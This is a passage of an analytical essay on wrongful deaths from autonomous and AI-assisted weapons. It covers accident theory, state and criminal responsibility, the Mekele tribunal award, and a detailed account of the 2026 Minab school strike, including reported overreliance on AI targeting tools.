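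The new definition of an autonomous weapon may make a tolerance level harder to apply. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts that work together can change from one attack to the next. It is not always possible to know in advance which combination will count as the weapon. A regulator can license a drug because every pill of that type is the same. If a drone takes its targets from one radar on Monday and another on Tuesday, its error rate may change too, and testing Monday's combination may be of little use in predicting Tuesday's errors.

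Outsiders may also find it hard to check a government's figures. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that nothing in the final report of the talks should be read as requiring countries to share source code or training data.

Governments then had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted the supporters halfway through the CCW's review conference in November. But the conference works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened from its original plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and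 restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed this as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A mandate to draft something is better than none, but Russia and the United States can each veto the result, so a limit on errors that either finds inconvenient is unlikely to be adopted.

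For now, each country that builds or buys these weapons sets its own acceptable level of error. In the United States, the Pentagon's directive leaves the minimum thresholds to officials. Suppliers can set a level too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons, at least until it could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Taken literally, this condition is a strict tolerance level. The US government blacklisted the company, and on the same day the Pentagon reached a replacement deal with OpenAI.

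## Harm that is not a malfunction

A supplier's promise that a weapon won't misfire covers only part of what can go wrong, because many wrongful deaths happen when everything works as specified. Officials may still call these deaths malfunctions, which can hide three different causes: a specification that permitted the harm, an unplanned interaction among working parts, or a decision to use a system in conditions where it was known to make mistakes.

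### Specifications that permit the harm

Around 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time such weapons had killed anyone (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the area selected for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

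If that is literally true, a farmer who walked into the field would have died too, with every drone working as intended. An engineer could call this an insufficiency of specification, which suggests an oversight. But if the people who ordered the swarm considered who else might be in the field and accepted the risk, they made a choice, and engineers have nothing to fix until someone orders a more discriminating weapon. According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone would have been a similar case if it had got round the building and hit the gas station's tanks.

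### Accidents among working parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but it appeared shut from the control room because the indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

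Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, so people have little time to intervene. Perrow expected small failures in a system with both properties to combine into a disaster sooner or later, however careful everyone was. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

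The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits this description, if Scharre's account is right. A false missile track, an automatic firing mode and an order to make the launchers ready were each manageable alone, but together they caused missiles to launch before anyone could work out what was happening.

The accidents Perrow describes usually start with something breaking. Leveson argues that an accident can also happen when nothing has failed. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, software and organisations have to keep a system within safe limits. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, perhaps because a controller lacks information or has a wrong picture of the situation.

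One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in December 1999. The lander's software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors had detected a real movement, and the software had responded to a landing signal as it should. But the software's requirements didn't mention the jolt, so the programmers had no reason to make the software ignore it.

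Nobody has a good way of measuring the complexity and coupling in Perrow's theory, so it is easy to decide after a failure that the system had too much of both. An official could also use the theory to argue that a disaster was inevitable. Leveson's approach gives investigators more to look for, since they can check who was supposed to enforce each limit and what information those people had. However, almost any accident can be described as a loss of control, so the description explains little until someone identifies the missing control.

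### Using a system where it is known to err

The remaining cause is a decision to use a system where it is known to be unreliable. Suppose a weather service knows that its flood model is unreliable in one valley but uses it there anyway, and a village floods without warning. The model has performed no worse than the service expected. Either a better model or a phone call to someone who could see the river would have helped.

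Investigators can't find this cause by examining the machine. They need to know who had been told about the errors and whether a check was possible in the time available.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

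The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that listing to set the coordinates for the strike.

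An analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets.

Senior commanders also bypassed more general alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

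The role of AI is less clear. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, which included Anthropic's Claude model. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Claude doesn't directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Early in the inquiry, officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely to be the cause. By September, according to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), Bloomberg was reporting that the internal inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

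Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company's statement and Bloomberg's report could both be true. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed. A program can process a wrong record correctly, and people can then trust the result more than they should. Just Security raises the concern that the software may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it an air of analytical confidence.

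Nothing made public suggests that the missiles malfunctioned. Other missiles given the same coordinates would have hit the same school, so this was a design failure in the broad sense. The unlinked tool is a good example of Leveson's missing information, because the analyst's note could be stored in one working system while officers used another. But if Cohen's sources are right, the decision to bypass the alerts matters most. Anyone who had followed the alerts and looked at recent satellite pictures could have seen a school with a sports field, even without a link between the two systems.

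The commanders seem to have known that many records were old, which is different from knowing that this building was a school. That difference matters a great deal in criminal law but less for prevention.

The alerts were also only warnings, which ISO 12100 ranks below guards. The equivalent of an interlocked gate would be software that kept a target off the strike list until someone had compared an old record with a recent image. Commanders would object that they sometimes need to act faster than that. They could have an override for urgent cases that recorded who used it and why, but if people used it every day, it would soon be no better than a warning.

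### Who approved the strike, and what the Pentagon has published

Cohen's sources said that people approved the strikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

It is harder to say how much checking those approvals involved. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That rate shows how much checking the military would have needed, but not how long anyone spent on the school, since teams work in parallel and may have prepared many of the targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and make sure they are striking military targets.

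The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, though it had good evidence much earlier. The Associated Press (2026) quotes an official who said the military knew almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third and fullest stage.

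A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of a separate investigation in April. A US official told CNN that it was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. That is plausible, given the building's history. However, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the report had been nearly finished for months. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran for the strike, said in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

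Most of what is known about the decisions therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame a database, a program or each other.

### Heller, Bo and the idea of a non-criminal accident

Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks critics make too much of the fact that nobody may be criminally responsible when such a weapon kills civilians. In passages that Bo quotes, he points out that the same is true of ordinary weapons. In a long war, a normally reliable cruise missile will probably malfunction at some point and kill civilians. If the soldier who fired it "did not suspect that it might malfunction", the soldier has committed no crime. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime either. For Heller, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they cause more deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible than human soldiers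 do.

Bo agrees that this gap in accountability already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that errors in modern targeting tend to be systemic, because they come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines. She cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable for the person who commits it. An officer who has seconds to review a target and only the computer's data to go on may make such an error.

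Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan examine such patterns in *'Mistakes' in War* (2024). In earlier work for The New York Times, Khan studied more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties. In a passage Bo quotes, they describe how civilians can die in an attack for which nobody in the chain of decisions feels to blame. The officer who estimates casualties may feel the commander forced an unrealistically low figure. The commander believes the information was good and the expected deaths were within the limits. Afterwards, both can blame the intelligence. Hathaway and Khan suspect that the word "mistake" can hide how much went wrong.

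A simple calculation shows how an error can be unpredictable in one sense and foreseeable in another. Suppose a military has records of 1,000 fixed targets, all ten years old, and that each year one site in 500 changes from military to civilian use. The chance that a given site has changed is

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02,

so about 20 of the targets are now civilian. Nobody could say which 20 without looking. If it takes an analyst an hour to check each site, 25 analysts could check them all in a 40-hour week. These numbers are invented, but a military could estimate the real ones from a sample of its own records. It could not then call the next wrong strike a surprise.

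Heller's cruise missile is different because the soldier who fires it can't check for a hidden defect. His argument depends on the soldier suspecting nothing, but the alerts at Minab gave commanders reason to suspect their records. Heller could still reply that Minab supports his main point, since people approved those strikes and a court may never convict any of them.

According to a Just Security analysis, a war crimes conviction is unlikely. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that someone intentionally attacked civilians or civilian objects, and negligence isn't enough. The United States isn't a party to that treaty, but its own war crimes law is also hard to apply to an honest targeting error. Dereliction of duty under US military law would be a more realistic charge because it can rest on negligence. The analysis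 predates the reports of bypassed alerts, which strengthen the case for dereliction but don't prove intent, because a commander can't learn from an alert about old data that a building is full of children.

As people's role shrinks to supervising machines, Bo expects criminal courts to look more at failures to supervise and at whether the risk to civilians was foreseeable. She doesn't claim that every such error can be foreseen. With some trained systems, it may be impossible to establish what a developer or user could have predicted.

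### Why a state can be responsible without a guilty person

A state can break international law even if none of its officials has committed a crime. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. These rules don't generally require a guilty mind. Armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever a commander does on duty counts as the state's act, even if the commander disobeyed orders.

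The obligation itself may be harder to define. Pacholska imagines a base with an automatic defence system that can attack people as well as missiles. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base carrying machetes for protection. They ignore the lights and audio warnings, and the system identifies them as a threat.

In one version of the story, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and the commander approves the attack. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that this was an honest and reasonable mistake, and so broke no law, if the commander could have done nothing more to check. Lawyers disagree about this, since some hold that an attack on civilians is always a breach, whatever the attacker believed. If Pacholska is right, nobody is responsible, but the gap in responsibility comes from the law of war and would be the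 same if the sentries had made the mistake without a computer.

In the other version, the system fires by itself. Nobody has done everything feasible to verify the target, so there is a breach. The state is responsible for the commander's decision to use the system, and no one has to prove that anybody meant to kill villagers.

The duty to verify is the easier one to apply at Minab. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it requires doing "everything feasible" to confirm that a target is military, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that it isn't. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. Pacholska's commander has perhaps a minute in the dark, but the school was a fixed building that had been visible in commercial satellite images for years, and the United States chose the day the war began. Just Security finds the strike difficult to reconcile with the duty, and counts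 the failure to verify as a separate breach from the attack on a civilian building.

Just Security reports three hits and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second hit directly. Other accounts mention two missiles. Failing to stop the later strikes might be another breach if someone could have stopped them after seeing the first. If all the missiles were already on their way, the decisions that mattered were made before launch.

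Pacholska also shows why governments might want to call a weapon's failure a "malfunction". International law usually treats a simple mechanical breakdown in a weapon as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the harm. A design failure that the state overlooked may not be excused, because many states have a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them. The law is unsettled when an AI system supplies wrong intelligence. Lawyers could call this a technical error, which traditionally doesn't breach international law, or a mistake of fact, which has to be reasonable. Pacholska warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility for a target list by having a computer write it.

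### What repeated misses proved at Mekele

An international tribunal has ruled on a similar defence. On 5 June 1998, during a war between the two countries, Eritrean aircraft attacked the Ethiopian city of Mekele. Their target was the airport, but two of the aircraft dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ayder neighbourhood, killing dozens of civilians. Eritrea said this was an accident and therefore not unlawful.

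The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, set up under the two countries' peace treaty, decided the claim in April 2004. It rejected Ethiopia's argument that Eritrea had bombed the neighbourhood deliberately. The airport was a legitimate target, and Eritrea had good reasons to use its few aircraft against it. The Commission also accepted that Eritrea had to rely on inexperienced crews. It considered how the same mistake could have happened on both aircraft by accident, for instance if people who barely knew the equipment had loaded the same wrong target data into both computers.

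The Commission applied the duty to take all feasible precautions, which a state can breach without intent. Some bombing runs had come nowhere near the airport, so the Commission inferred that Eritrea had not taken essential care. Eritrea then made matters worse by not acting to prevent a repeat. The Commission held it liable for the deaths, injuries and damage.

Two misses can be much stronger evidence of carelessness than one. Suppose a careful crew misses this badly on one run in 20, and a careless crew on one run in two. A single miss is then ten times as likely from a careless crew, and two independent misses are 100 times as likely (0.25 against 0.0025). But if both computers held the same wrong data, the misses weren't independent, and the second is little evidence about the pilots. It suggests instead that nobody had checked the data. Eritrea could reasonably be held responsible for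 that too, so it would still be fair to infer carelessness, though these figures would no longer apply.

The Mekele award doesn't mean every stray bomb is unlawful. In a 2005 award that Pacholska discusses, the same Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no proof of intent "or other unlawful conduct". Artillery can damage houses near a lawful target even when its crew is careful. At Mekele, however, the misses themselves were evidence of poor precautions.

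Minab is similar, since wrong data sent working weapons to a school. The evidence of carelessness may be stronger at Minab, because the US commanders had reportedly been warned, whereas Eritrea's crews were inexperienced. But no comparable tribunal exists for Iran and the United States, and both would have to agree to one.

### Proposals for new rules

Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that existing law is adequate for weapons that choose their own targets. Criminal law requires a person who intended a particular attack, but the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone "selected a target category, not a victim". When a drone flies without a radio link, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, and nobody may ever find out what the drone detected.

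The proposals are for a binding treaty that would place enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers the UN expert group's 2026 report a good start, but objects that it gives technology companies no responsibility and leaves a gap for weapons that operate unobserved.

Duties on states make sense because a tribunal can judge how well a state tested and supervised its weapons without finding out what one officer was thinking, which is also why the Mekele claim succeeded. Company liability could also help, since a manufacturer may be the only one able to correct a flaw. But in the United States, manufacturers could raise the contractor defence unless Congress changed the law, and the government could still keep the evidence secret.

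The treaty is unlikely to be agreed soon, after the review conference in November failed to agree on binding rules. It might not have covered Minab anyway, because officers approved the strikes. Human approval can keep a system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even with very little checking. Pacholska complained in 2022 that the debate focused on the final stage of an attack and neglected AI in intelligence, although faulty intelligence is the most frequent cause of such incidents.

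Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. An army could require such features in a contract without waiting for a treaty, and a check for old records would be an obvious first one.

### Blaming the nearest operator, or nobody

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine, a person she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's cases the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Bo cites her finding that as automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot.

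The crash in Tempe followed this pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no charges against Uber, which had designed the delay in braking. The charge had a basis, because the operator had been looking at her phone, but it did not cover the decisions that had made her attention the last safeguard.

At Minab, the people most directly involved might be the officers who set the coordinates, or whoever last handled the DIA's record. A charge of dereliction is easiest to bring against someone with a narrow, well-defined duty, which often means someone junior. If the reports are right, prosecuting one targeting officer would leave out the commanders who bypassed the alerts and the people who left the analyst's tool unconnected to the database. It might also leave out staffing decisions. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That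 Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's report, lists cuts to the office for protecting civilians among the causes.

The opposite worry is that blaming "the system" excuses everyone. Bo fears that responsibility could become so diffuse that it is "effectively erased". A phrase such as "overreliance on AI" can have this effect because it leaves out who relied on the AI too much and who allowed it.

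Bo and Elish are both right, because an error can have many causes even when a few people had much more power than others to prevent it. An investigator can list the people involved and find out what each one knew and could change. An officer with 20 seconds and one screen could do little, but a commander who could have delayed the strike for a day, or an official who had years to connect two databases, could do a lot.

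### Why keep the word "malfunction"?

Some harms are caused by breakdowns. If the official account is right, the gun at Lohatlha swung round because a pin sheared, and a tribunal looking for a reckless commander would not have found one. A cruise missile with a cracked fin can hit a school even if its users had checked that morning that the coordinates were right. If critics call every wrongful death a policy choice, armies have less reason to find and replace defective parts.

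There is also a case for keeping blame out of an inquiry, at least at first, because people tell investigators more if they don't expect to be punished for what they say. Aviation has done this for decades. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and courts or regulators deal with blame separately.

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines. NASA began running one in 1976. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to the system, and the US aviation regulator usually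 waives penalties for those who do.

Like United's warning, the note about the school in Minab recorded a problem someone had noticed, but the information never reached the people who needed it. The inquiry after the strike has not assigned blame, and Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

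Aviation's protection is also limited, since the waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes accidents and crimes. A pilot who misread a chart and reported it would normally keep their licence, but one who switched off a working alarm to save time would get no protection. Under a similar rule, the analyst who used a tool with no link to the target database could speak freely, while commanders who knowingly bypassed the alerts would still be held accountable.
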